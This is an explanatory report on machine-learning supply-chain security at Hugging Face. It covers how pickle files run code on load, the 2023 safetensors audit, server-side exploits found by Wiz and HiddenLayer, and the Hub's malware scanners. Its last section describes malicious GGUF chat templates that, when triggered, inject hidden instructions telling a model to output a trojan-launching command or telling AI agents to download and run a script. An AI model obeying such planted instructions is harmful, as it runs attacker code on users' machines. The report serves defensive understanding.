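# Hugging Face's safetensors audit and its blog posts on machine-learning supply-chain security

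## How loading a model file can run an attacker's code, and why Hugging Face did not ban pickle

The company Hugging Face runs the Hub, the largest public site for sharing AI models. Anyone can upload a model for others to download and run on their own machines. The Hub also hosts datasets and demo applications called Spaces. In September 2026 it had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and over 18 million users, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. It had 2.7 million models in April, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of Python's file-loading code.

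Huang was announcing that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The purchase has not closed. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was expected to close in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that the date had not changed and that regulators had not yet cleared the deal. Until they do, Hugging Face belongs to its current shareholders. Nvidia had already invested in it before the deal. Huang has promised that the Hub will stay open to all model builders and all makes of chip.

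A model's supply chain is the files, code, services and credentials it depends on before someone runs it. Since 2023, Hugging Face has written on its blog about several weak points in this chain. The oldest is the model file. For years, the usual kind of model file could run a program when someone opened it.

### What happens when a program loads a pickle

A trained model exists in a computer's memory as a set of tensors, which are multi-dimensional arrays of numbers. To share the model, a program has to serialize it, which means writing the tensors out as a string of bytes from which another program can rebuild them. Some serialization formats hold only data. JSON, a text format common on the web, can contain numbers, text, lists and little else, and a program that reads it only has to copy them into memory. Pickle, the format built into the Python programming language, instead stores a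 list of instructions, which a program carries out when it loads the file.

Python loads a pickle with a small interpreter, which reads the instructions in order and keeps the data it is working on in a stack, where each new item goes on top. *Pickle Scanning*, a page of Hugging Face's Hub documentation, breaks down a pickle that holds one sentence of text into five harmless instructions. The first gives the version of the format, the second gives the length of what follows, the third puts the sentence on the stack, the fourth stores it for reuse, and the fifth stops the interpreter, which returns the top item on the stack.

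Other instructions can do more. One imports a named function from Python's libraries. Another takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. A file can therefore import a function that prints text, use it to print a taunt, and then rebuild the friend's message as before. Anyone who loads the file sees the taunt on the screen and still receives the message intact. The documentation contains a demonstration much like this. The file could just as easily call a function that deletes files, and the user would still receive the object they expected.

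Running code while loading a file has legitimate uses. The documentation for Python's *pickle* module gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line. To restore it, Python must run code that reopens the text file and skips forward to where the object left off. Machine-learning libraries rebuild their own complicated objects in similar ways. A pickle stores a function by name, without its code, so it can call only functions the loading machine already has. This doesn't stop an attacker, because Python comes with functions that run any piece of text as a program. An attacker who controls a pickle therefore has arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program they choose on someone else's machine. Python's maintainers warn at the top of the documentation page that the module "is not secure" and tell users to load only data they trust.

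All this happens during loading, before the model makes any predictions, so anyone who tries out a suspect model to see whether it behaves well has already run any malicious code in the file.

Malicious models have already been found on the Hub. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of pickle on the Hub that proposes a safer way to load it, reviews these earlier discoveries. Almost all of the models were pickles. Some collected details of the victim's system, some stole credentials, and some gave the attacker remote control.

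### From the 2023 warning to the Wiz research

In 2023, Hugging Face announced the results of an outside audit of safetensors, its own file format, which stores tensors and no code. In the announcement, which also appeared as EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, Hugging Face warned that a malicious file posing as a model could give an attacker full control of a user's computer without the user's knowledge. It added that security specialists knew this well but most people in machine learning did not. PyTorch, the main library for building models, uses pickle as its default format for weights. For the PyTorch files already on the Hub, Hugging Face wrote, "the best we can do is flag suspicious-looking files."

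A year after that warning to people who download models, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz showed that malicious pickles also put Hugging Face's own servers at risk. Hugging Face offers a service that runs models from the Hub on its servers, so that visitors can try them without installing anything. The researchers uploaded a malicious pickle and requested a prediction from it, which ran their code inside Hugging Face's computing environment. From there they obtained credentials that, by their account, could have given them access to other customers' models. Hugging Face already scanned pickles and marked the ones it judged dangerous, but the service ran marked models anyway because so many users still relied on the format.

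In *Hugging Face partners with Wiz Research to Improve AI Security* (2024), Hugging Face acknowledged "shortcomings of our sandboxed compute environments", which are meant to isolate programs from everything outside them. It said it had resolved all issues related to the exploit. Wiz agreed that the two companies had worked together on mitigations, but added that Hugging Face was still checking whether these were sufficient through its annual penetration test, in which testers attack a system on its owner's behalf. Hugging Face was also a Wiz customer by then, so the two accounts are not wholly independent.

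The attack required both a file that could run code and weak isolation between customers. Wiz's second finding exposed weak isolation without involving a pickle file. Any developer who creates a Space supplies instructions for building it, and the researchers used those instructions to reach an internal store of application images, where they could have overwritten other customers' images. A company that runs strangers' programs as a service therefore needs strong isolation whatever file formats it accepts.

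### The three options

Hugging Face also explained its pickle policy in the Wiz post, under a heading that called the format "the insecure elephant in the room". It saw three options: ban pickle files, do nothing, or keep allowing them while reducing the risk as far as was reasonable and practicable. It chose the third option "for now".

Hugging Face continued to allow pickle because people in machine learning still used it often. Many of those uses were for testing or carried little risk, and for them a familiar, easy format was more attractive than a secure one. The company also wanted people to be able to work with the tools they chose, and it said it would consider the effect on users before withdrawing any. It described allowing pickle as a burden on its engineering and security teams.

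Hugging Face listed safeguards for its users and its own servers. For users, it had documented the risks, set up automated scanners, and put warning labels on the files they flagged. It had also made safetensors "a first class citizen" of the Hub, partly to protect people who did not understand the danger. On its own servers, it had divided up and strengthened the areas where models run.

Hugging Face then complained that it had done most of this alone. It wrote that the open-source projects upstream of it and the large technology and security firms had been "largely silent" on solutions. The complaint has some merit, although Hugging Face credits Microsoft in the same post as a partner in building picklescan, one of the scanners. PyTorch had also added a restricted loading mode that refuses most function calls, which Kellas and colleagues date to version 1.13 in November 2022. But PyTorch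 left the mode off by default, so anyone who used the ordinary loading command got the full pickle interpreter, and Hugging Face could not change that from the Hub.

At the end of the post, Nicolas Patry, the creator of safetensors, asked people to start replacing their pickle files because pickle "may be unsupported in the near future." Elsewhere in the post, the company said only that ending support was "not out of the question."

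### Would a ban have been better?

The argument for a ban starts from Python's own advice not to load pickles from untrusted sources, which makes a site where anyone can upload a poor place to distribute them. Labels help only people who read a model's page before downloading, not scripts that fetch the model by name. Hugging Face tells users in its documentation that its scan is not foolproof and that they are responsible for checking files themselves, but few of them have the skill to do so.

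A ban might also have disrupted fewer people than the traffic suggests. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, pickle was present in 44.9% of repositories (the Hub's folders, each usually holding one model) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Those repositories had 2.1 billion downloads a month, but about 1.7 billion of these went to repositories that also offered a safetensors copy. The figures count repository downloads rather than the files people opened, so they overstate how often anyone loads a pickle. In 2023, Hugging Face's transformers library already preferred the safetensors copy if the user had safetensors installed. For most of this traffic, removing the pickle would have inconvenienced mainly people with old software.

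A ban would have hurt the remaining models. Kellas and colleagues found that 21% of the models were available only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel. Pickle-only repositories drew over 400 million downloads a month. A script cannot always convert these models, because some hold more than weights. For example, the file for a popular flair model that picks out names in English text calls functions that PyTorch's restricted mode does not permit. Kellas and colleagues checked the calls by hand and found them benign. A format that stores only tensors cannot hold such calls, so flair's developers would have to rewrite how the library saves and loads models.

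A ban on the Hub would also not have affected the use of pickle elsewhere. When PyTorch's developers later argued for safer loading, they cited an attack by an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, who had planted malicious code in the saved models of a large training cluster. Restricting uploads to a public site would not have prevented that attack.

Going by these figures, a complete ban in 2024 would have broken a lot of working software, so Hugging Face was right to hesitate. The case for a partial ban is much stronger. The company could have left existing files in place and refused new pickles that contained only weights, either immediately or after a set date. Its list of three options does not include this, and a warning without a deadline gave publishers little reason to hurry.

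### Pickle uploads and PyTorch's defaults in late 2026

The Hub still accepts pickles. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia, Hugging Face's prospective owner. The Hub had labeled 21 of the files "unsafe" but kept hosting them, including one with about 600,000 downloads a month. The label means only that a scanner flagged the file, and Qin and colleagues treat the labeled files as benign in their own tests. In the Hub's documentation, Hugging Face says it scans every uploaded pickle and displays what the file imports. The documentation doesn't mention rejecting any, and it still includes the remark that pickle "isn't going anywhere soon".

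Even so, the share has probably fallen. The 9.3% covers only recent repositories, while the 44.9% from March 2025 covers popular repositories of any age, so the two numbers do not directly measure a decline. They do suggest that people publishing new models now rarely choose pickle. Hugging Face has also become less willing to accept the risk. In *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the company called the risk of running malicious code acceptable when machine learning was young but unacceptable once sharing open models had become central to the field, though it did not announce an end to pickle support.

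PyTorch itself made the larger change when it made its restricted loading mode the default in version 2.6, which *Weekly Project News* dates to January 29, 2025. mikaylagawarecki's *BC-Breaking Change*, the announcement on PyTorch's developer forum, explains the mechanism. Previously, the ordinary loading command passed the file to Python's pickle module, which imports and calls whatever the file names. The new default uses a rewritten interpreter that imports nothing on the file's instructions and calls only a short list of approved functions needed to rebuild plain tensors. Files of ordinary weights load as before, but a file that contains an entire model object fails with an error, and some other kinds of content require the user to approve extra functions by name. In its release notes, PyTorch called this an important security improvement and warned that it would break existing code.

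Users can still turn the restriction off, and some libraries do it for them. The flair library, for example, disables it so that its models will load. Its users then run the full interpreter and rely on the Hub's scanner and their own judgment for protection. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219, or 15.4%, held at least one model that the restricted mode would reject. Those 219 had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The new default also covers only files loaded with PyTorch's own command, so a program that calls Python's pickle module directly is as exposed as before.

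However, the attack that Python's maintainers warn about no longer works by default in the common case, where someone uses a current version of PyTorch to load a file presented as model weights. PyTorch has changed how it saves models less than how it loads them. In April 2026, Hugging Face reported that it was working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself could save models as safetensors.

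## The 2023 safetensors audit and the change of default format

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 so that people could share a model's weights without sharing code. A safetensors file contains only numbers and a description of how to read them. The loader mainly checks the description and copies the data, and most of the problems auditors found in 2023 concerned those checks.

### The layout of a safetensors file

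A safetensors file has three parts, according to the specification in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The JSON header comes next and lists each tensor's name, data type, shape, and the offsets where its data begins and ends. The rest of the file is raw data.

Hugging Face's announcement of the audit, written with the research group EleutherAI, includes a short example that saves one tensor, "embeddings", with 10 rows and 100 columns. PyTorch uses four bytes per number by default, so these 1,000 numbers need 4,000 bytes, and the tensor's offsets must run from 0 to 4,000.

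A loader can check all this with simple arithmetic. The library's current code, in docs.rs' *tensor.rs*, first rejects any header longer than 100 million bytes, because such a header could overwhelm the program reading it. It then checks that the first tensor starts at 0 and that each later tensor starts where the previous one ended, which rules out overlaps and gaps. For each tensor, it multiplies the dimensions by the size of one number and compares the result with the offsets. The example passes because 10 × 100 × 4 is 4,000. Finally, the loader adds up the eight opening bytes, the header and the data, and requires the total to equal the file's length. With a 72-byte header, the example file must be exactly 4,080 bytes long.

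The version the auditors examined lacked this last check, so anyone could add bytes after the final tensor and the file would still load normally.

### What the auditors found

Two consultants from Trail of Bits, a security firm in New York, reviewed one version of the library from March 20 to 24, 2023, for a total of two person-weeks. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists EleutherAI as the client and Hugging Face and Stability AI as additional recipients. All three organizations planned to make safetensors their default format, so they had an interest in a good result, but they published the report in full.

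The consultants read the code, ran automated analysis tools and wrote tests that saved and reloaded random tensors to see whether the data came back unchanged. They reported ten findings, none of high severity. On April 26 they reviewed Hugging Face's fixes and counted nine findings as resolved.

| Finding | Severity | Hugging Face's fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Loader accepts extra data after the last tensor | Medium | New check on the file's length |
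| 2. Size calculations can overflow | Medium | Arithmetic that detects overflow |
| 3. Loader accepts empty tensors | Informational | A ban, later reversed |
| 4. No limits on requests for part of a tensor | Low | New check against the tensor's shape |
| 5. Too few tests with malicious files | Medium | More tests and input checks |
| 6. Saving could crash on malformed header data | Informational | Removal of the code that could crash |
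| 7. Unclear JSON rules | Low | Clearer documentation |
| 8. Conversion tool can run code hidden in a pickle | Undetermined | Warning and confirmation prompt |
| 9. Loose version requirements for Python dependencies | Low | Stricter version requirements |
| 10. No check for infinite or undefined numbers | Informational | Documentation of the behavior |

Hugging Face fixed the third finding, but then learned that PyTorch and other libraries produce models with empty tensors. It reversed the fix so that those models would still load.

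The missing length check (finding 1) made polyglot files possible. A polyglot is a file that is valid in two formats, so two programs can read it differently. Some formats, including ZIP and PDF, allow unrelated data before their own, so an attacker could append a ZIP archive of malware to a working safetensors model. The model format of Keras, another machine-learning library, is also a ZIP archive, so an attacker could instead append a second model with a hidden backdoor. One program would load the harmless model and another the backdoored one. The consultants demonstrated the problem by making their own report a polyglot that opens as a PDF and unzips into four example files. The loader now rejects any file with data left over at the end.

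The second finding was an integer overflow in the calculation of a tensor's size. Suppose a header lists a tensor with a single dimension of 2⁶² + 1,000. At four bytes per number, the tensor would need 2⁶⁴ + 4,000 bytes. A 64-bit integer wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so the library would have calculated a size of 4,000 bytes and accepted offsets from 0 to 4,000. A program that later asked for part of the tensor could crash. The library now detects the overflow and refuses the file.

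Finding 7 arose because the JSON standard does not specify how programs should handle duplicate names. According to Dahlgren and colleagues, Hugging Face's library rejected a header with duplicates, Python's built-in JSON reader kept the last entry, and a popular reader for the Go language used the first. Two programs could load different weights from the same file. The old specification, in docs.rs' *safetensors 0.2.8*, had no rule about duplicates. The current one forbids them but adds that some readers may not enforce the rule. Hugging Face can't do much more, because other people write their own loaders.

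The consultants rated the library "weak" on arithmetic, data handling and documentation, and "strong" on memory safety and error handling. In many older libraries, a size error lets a malicious file write outside the memory set aside for it, which can give an attacker control of the program. Safetensors is written in Rust, which blocks such access unless a programmer marks code as unsafe, and the core library had no unsafe code. Its arithmetic mistakes therefore led to crashes or wrong data, and the consultants found no way to use them to run malicious code.

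### Two summaries of the same audit

In their announcement, Hugging Face and EleutherAI wrote, "No critical security flaw leading to arbitrary code execution was found." They also mentioned the polyglots, the imprecise specification and the gaps in testing. In the audit report's summary, which sounds much worse, Dahlgren and colleagues wrote of "significant flaws that could impact system confidentiality, integrity, or availability".

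Both statements are accurate if the first is about loading a safetensors file. The consultants found no way for such a file to run code, and the main reason to replace pickle was that its files can. A file that can crash a program, or that two programs read as different models, is still a significant problem for a format promoted as safe.

But the announcement omitted finding 8, which the consultants titled "PyTorch conversion utility is vulnerable to arbitrary code execution". It should have included the finding, even though the tool is separate from the loader and the consultants had not determined how severe the problem was. Readers who wanted to switch to the safer format were the people most likely to use the tool.

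The audit also lasted only a week. Dahlgren and colleagues warn that time-boxed reviews cannot find every flaw, and Hugging Face agreed in its announcement that nobody can prove there are none. A week is more reasonable for safetensors than for most software, since Hugging Face says the library has about 400 lines of code. But the code has changed since the audit, including to support numbers smaller than one byte, which required new size calculations.

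No public audit of the newer code seems to exist. Trail of Bits' catalog has one entry for the library, *SafeTensors* (2023), which records the two-week review. Kellas and colleagues refer to "independent security audits" in the plural but cite only the 2023 report and its announcement.

### The advice that Hugging Face did not take

Trail of Bits also advised Hugging Face to change the format itself by replacing JSON in the next version with an unambiguous custom binary header. It urged Hugging Face to add a signature and a version number before more people adopted safetensors. A signature is a fixed series of bytes at the start of a file that identifies its format.

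Hugging Face has not made any of these changes. Under the current specification, a file still starts with the header's length, followed by JSON. Hugging Face's documentation calls the choice of JSON "pretty arbitrary" but defends it because people can read it and it takes very little time to process compared with the tensors. Adding a signature now would make new files incompatible with existing loaders, which would read the signature as the header's length and reject the file.

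The specification requires the header to begin with an opening brace, which helps programs recognize the format, but the library does not enforce this rule. The check is in the code but switched off, with a note to add it in version 0.4.0, although CERN's copy of the Python package index shows that version 0.8.0 came out in June 2026. The practical risk is small, since the JSON reader would still reject anything except blank space before the brace. The index has no version 1.0, which Hugging Face had promised "in the near future" in 2023, and its latest entry is a test release of version 0.9.0 from September 24, 2026.

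### The danger in converting old models

To convert a pickle to safetensors, a program must first load the pickle. Hugging Face's conversion tool did this with PyTorch's unrestricted loading command, so a malicious pickle could run its code during the conversion, even though the new file would contain no code. Dahlgren and colleagues left the severity of this problem undetermined because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the tool on its own servers, or with what protection.

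The consultants recommended adding a warning in the short term and, in the long term, either switching to PyTorch's restricted loading mode, which already existed, or removing the tool. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and the consultants marked the finding as resolved. This protected people who ran the tool themselves and read the warning, but it did not make the conversion safer.

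Hugging Face ran the tool on its servers. Anyone could enter the name of a public model on a web page. The service would convert the model, and an official Hugging Face bot would send the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner could accept or ignore. In February 2024, the AI-security company HiddenLayer reported that the service still loaded pickles without restrictions. The confirmation prompt appeared only when someone ran the tool from the command line, so it had no effect on the web service.

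HiddenLayer's researchers showed that a malicious model could run code on the live conversion service. An attacker could have used this to send pull requests to any repository in the official bot's name, alter other people's models during conversion, or access the private repositories of users who converted a private model. The researchers tested a lasting takeover only on an imitation of the service that they had built, and they did not take the bot's credentials. They found no evidence of such an attack, though they questioned whether one might have happened earlier.

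The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of its changes. An altered model would have been hard to spot, because a valid safetensors file can still contain weights that an attacker has tampered with, and people cannot judge weights by reading them.

HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing so that it could shut down or protect the service, but did not report what Hugging Face did. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, noticed a peak of 131 conversions on March 27, 2024, about five weeks after HiddenLayer's article. They suggest that Hugging Face had released a repaired version of the tool, but say they have no concrete evidence.

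### How safetensors became the default

The 2023 announcement set out two remaining steps for Hugging Face's transformers library, which would install safetensors automatically and later save new models in the format unless the user chose otherwise. The first step came in version 4.30.0, whose release notes, *pypi transformers 4.30.0*, cite the audit. The second came in version 4.35.0 in November 2023, under the heading "Safetensors serialization by default" in *pypi transformers 4.35.0*. After that, users with an up-to-date version of the library could avoid pickle when saving models without knowing about it.

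Speed was also part of the format's appeal. The announcement claimed it was "around 100x faster on CPU" (a computer's main processor). This is Hugging Face's own figure, and the announcement does not describe the test behind it. The library's documentation is more cautious, calling loading on the main processor "extremely fast" compared with pickle, and loading on graphics chips as fast as PyTorch or faster. Safetensors can avoid an extra copy of the data that PyTorch makes on the main processor, and it lets a program read one tensor without reading the whole file. Hugging Face reports that the format cut the time to load BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics chips from 10 minutes to 45 seconds. One developer quoted by Casey and colleagues thought safetensors was more about speed than security.

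The new default did not convert models already on the Hub. Casey and colleagues examined 1,032 repositories that were created before safetensors was released and changed by their owners in 2024. They found 418 updates that added safetensors files, 95.7% of which came from accepted pull requests from the conversion tool. Older models therefore moved to the safer format largely through the service that HiddenLayer had shown to be vulnerable. Most of the other updates came after November 2023, which fits with the new default in transformers, but there were only about 18 of them.

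Across the Hub, owners had accepted only 13.9% of the conversion tool's pull requests, and 83.5% were still open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Casey and colleagues suggest that owners may have been hesitant or lacked trust in the tool, and some owners complained of corrupted files or worse performance after conversion. But only 27 of the requests had two or more comments from human developers. Since anyone could request a conversion of anyone else's model, many owners may have abandoned the repository or never noticed the request.

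In the sample, 98.7% of the repositories that adopted safetensors also kept their PyTorch files. This helps to explain why pickle was still so common in the March 2025 figures from Kellas and colleagues, more than two years after the release of safetensors. *PickleFuzzer* notes that monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle had roughly quadrupled over the previous two years. However, the number of repositories popular enough for the study grew about sevenfold over its course, from 2,296 to 16,661, so the rise in downloads reflects the growth of the Hub more than a return to pickle.

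Pickle was much less common in the recent repositories that Qin and colleagues examined. They also checked the files more carefully than Kellas and colleagues, who identified formats by file extension, by using scan results and further tests to confirm that a file was a pickle. Their results, together with the other evidence, suggest that changing the default worked much better than asking owners to convert what they had already published.

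### The move to the PyTorch Foundation

On April 8, 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Hugging Face transferred the project's trademark, code repository and governance to the Linux Foundation. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work, and neither the format nor the way programs use it changed. Nvidia should therefore not gain control of the trademark or governance when it buys Hugging Face, although it would employ the two lead maintainers if they stayed.

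The move was mainly about governance, but in the Linux Foundation's announcement, *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project to Secure AI Model* (2026), Mark Collier, the PyTorch Foundation's executive director, said that safetensors "ensures secure model distribution". That claim is too strong, because the format prevents a file of weights from running code, but using the weights also requires a separate program that defines the model's structure and tells the computer what to do with them. If that program comes from the same stranger as the weights, loading the model can still run the stranger's code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines this risk on sites that host models.

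Storing a model's structure in a data file, along with its weights, does not guarantee that the model is safe to load. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) studied formats advertised as safe ways to store a complete model. They found six previously unknown flaws that let an attacker run code, including some in the "safe mode" of Keras, which describes models in JSON. Safetensors avoids this kind of flaw by storing much less than a complete model, so its users still have to decide whether to trust the code that comes with a model.

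## Scanning uploaded models with Protect AI and other partners

The Hub still accepts file formats that can run code, so Hugging Face scans uploaded files and labels those that look dangerous. At first it used only an antivirus program and picklescan. Between October 2024 and October 2025 it added results from several security companies.

### How the Hub checks a pickle

A pickle must name every function it calls, so Picklescan can find those names without running the file. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the scanner reads the file's instructions, notes each function they would import, and compares the names with lists of safe and dangerous functions. The Hub displays the imports next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious.

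The list for the documentation's file that prints a taunt includes "exec", which runs text as a program. Anyone who sees that name knows something is wrong before opening the file.

The scans start whenever someone adds or changes a file, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The antivirus program gives each file an "ok" or "infected" badge, and a single unsafe file puts a warning on the whole repository. A file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

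Picklescan's accuracy depends on its lists. Qin and colleagues note that it combines a list of allowed imports with a list of forbidden ones, while other scanners use mainly one or the other. A list of forbidden functions misses any dangerous function that nobody has added, while a list of allowed functions flags harmless ones that a developer wrote for a particular model. Hugging Face says it maintains its lists on a "best-effort" basis and does not actively audit Python packages.

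### What each partner added

Protect AI, which sells security software for AI, was the first partner. In October 2024 the Hub began to show results from Protect AI's scanner, Guardian. *Hugging Face Teams Up with Protect AI*, by mcpotato and sean-pai, gives the main reason, which is that formats other than pickle can also run code. Keras models, for example, can include a "Lambda layer", which holds Python code that the model's author wrote. Guardian checks these layers as well as pickles. It automatically scans every public model repository, and Hugging Face redesigned the Hub's pages to show results from several scanners for each file.

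Protect AI later extended Guardian to more formats, including Joblib, llamafile and TensorFlow's SavedModel. It also pays outside researchers to report flaws in model files. By April 2025 they had sent more than 200 reports, which the company built into its scans. One described a flaw in Keras, and Guardian was flagging affected models on the Hub before the flaw became public.

JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software, joined in March 2025 with a different method. Its scanner extracts any code in a model, turns it back into a readable form and examines what it does. JFrog (2025) said the scanner covered pickles, TensorFlow models, and GGUF and ONNX files, along with the configuration files that come with a model. The results link to an explanation of why JFrog judged a file dangerous or dismissed an alarm. Hugging Face welcomed this approach, and says in *Third-party scanner*,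 its documentation page on JFrog, that code in model weights "is not always malicious".

Models that pass can also receive a "JFrog Certified" checkmark, according to DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* (2025). The checkmark is riskier than a warning label because people may take it as a guarantee. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found that security-related wording strongly influenced how safe they felt, even where the protection had flaws.

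The Hub also uses ClamAV, an antivirus program that Cisco develops. Hugging Face's documentation had said that ClamAV did not cover attacks through pickle. In 2025, Cisco updated it to detect dangerous code in common model formats and agreed to provide scanning for every public file on the Hub.

The VirusTotal partnership of October 2025 added a database of known malware. For each file, the Hub looks up a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If VirusTotal has analyzed an identical file, the Hub shows whether it was clean or malicious. VirusTotal (2025) says the result for an unsafe file links to its full public report.

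The hash lookup works for any type of file, but only for files already in VirusTotal's records. Changing a single byte produces a different hash, so a newly made malicious model won't have a record there. xcid and bquintero (2025) wrote in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* that VirusTotal was "continuously" scanning more than 2.2 million public repositories, which makes the lookup sound like an inspection of the files' contents.

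They also promised that Hugging Face would share no file contents with VirusTotal. But in a 2026 analysis of an intrusion by AI agents at Hugging Face, HiddenLayer reported that Hugging Face had uploaded all the files from the repositories involved to VirusTotal, where researchers with a subscription can still get them. An investigation may justify an exception, but the promise included none.

### Why 352,000 issues are not 352,000 attacks

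Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by April 1, 2025. It had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" across 51,700 models, an average of about seven per affected model.

These figures do not show how much malware was on the Hub. Guardian treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, "regardless of intent", so even a harmless calculation in a Lambda layer can trigger an alert. Protect AI defends this policy by arguing that attackers can disguise their code, so a scanner cannot safely conclude that code is harmless by inspecting it. The company did not say how many of the 51,700 models were deliberately malicious.

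JFrog thought that such warnings were far too common. It examined all the models that the Hub had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of them harmless. The scans had flagged many of them for importing "getattr", a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can misuse it, but ordinary machine-learning libraries need it too. One flagged file was a test model labeled in its name as benign and a false positive if detected, and JFrog confirmed that it was harmless.

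The 96% is the share of warnings that were false, so of every 1,000 models marked unsafe, at most 40 were dangerous by JFrog's judgment. The share of harmless models that get a warning must be far lower. JFrog also used the figure to claim that its scanner "eliminates 96% of current false positives", but its analysis does not establish this because JFrog did not report how many of the harmless models its own scanner still flagged.

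JFrog also decided for itself which models were harmless. JFrog and Protect AI both sell tools that block dangerous models before they reach a customer's machines, so both have an interest in showing that free scanning is not enough.

Independent tests support part of JFrog's complaint. Digregorio and colleagues found that the Hub's scanners flagged harmless models, and that the Hub displayed the most severe result when scanners disagreed. Under that rule, adding a more accurate scanner cannot remove another scanner's false alarm.

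In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay (2026) tested three free scanners on pickle and PyTorch files they had made. They sorted the files into 70 malicious, 65 harmless and 10 damaged groups, and did not score the damaged ones.

| Scanner | Malicious groups flagged (of 70) | Harmless groups flagged (of 65) | Groups with no verdict (of 135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | 0 |
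| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 25 |
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 68 |

ModelScan, Protect AI's free scanner, made no mistakes on the groups it classified, but it classified only 49.6% of all groups. It failed to finish scanning 48 of the 70 malicious groups. The other two scanners rarely or never cleared a harmless file. The study did not test Guardian or picklescan, and the researchers had designed many of the harmless files to include unusual code, so these rates do not apply to the Hub. They do show that a scanner can avoid false alarms by leaving many files unclassified, or catch every attack by flagging almost every file.

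Guardian's strict policy suits a company that decides which models its employees may load, because someone can review each warning. It works less well as a public label. In March 2025, JFrog counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. People who often see that label on models they use without trouble will learn to ignore it.

### Missed threats and missing warnings

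Before it became a partner, Protect AI had criticized Hugging Face for missing too many unsafe models. It scanned more than 400,000 models from the Hub with ModelScan and found 3,354 that could run code when loaded or used. Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* reports that 1,347 of these (40%) had no "unsafe" mark. Most were missed because Hugging Face's scanner examined only pickles at the time, a gap that Guardian has since narrowed. But a few models called functions that the existing scan should have caught, and some repositories with a flagged file had no warning banner.

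Like the earlier count, this one covers models that could run code, whether or not anyone meant harm. JFrog reported clearer failures in 2025, including a model that the Hub's scanners had marked as safe although it ran malicious code when loaded. Digregorio and colleagues found that the Hub could label a file "Safe" even when the scanner did not support its format. That is worse than showing no label, because a visitor will assume a scanner examined the file and found nothing.

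Protect AI also pointed out that a user who loaded a flagged model from code saw no warning. This is probably still true. In July 2026 Hugging Face described only badges and messages on the Hub's pages, and its posts about the partnerships also describe results shown in a browser. PyTorch's restricted loading mode has made the consequences less serious, but it doesn't protect users who load formats that PyTorch does not handle.

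### A trojan stored after the weights

In November 2026 the security project Malspark found malicious models in GGUF, a format widely used to run language models on personal computers. A GGUF file contains weights and settings but no pickle. It usually has a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. The template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

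On November 26, Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the models had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The word "victims" in the title goes too far because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün acknowledges in the text. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

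Two of the models, with 1,946 of the downloads, came from an account called Mir2k. Each had a Windows trojan that gives an attacker remote control, stored after the last tensor. GGUF loaders never read that part of the file, so the models worked normally and the trojan did not start. Safetensors has refused files with such leftover data since 2023.

The attacker uploaded both models with clean templates and changed the templates days later, so a review on the first day would have found nothing wrong. The new templates contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran that command, it would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

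The other three models contained no hidden program. When a user's message included a common phrase, their template added an instruction for AI agents to download and run a script. This could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). File size may be one reason. Hugging Face wrote in its documentation in July that it scanned every file, but in late November Cornelißen cited that documentation for a 2 GB scanning limit. Judging by its name, one of the Mir2k models had nine billion weights, which would take up 2.25 GB even at two bits per weight.

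Publishing the models as safetensors would have blocked the hidden trojan but not the hidden instructions, because models in that format come with the same kind of template in a separate file. The templates in these attacks only added text, as chat templates are meant to do, and did not try to break into the user's computer, so a scanner that looks for dangerous functions would have found none.

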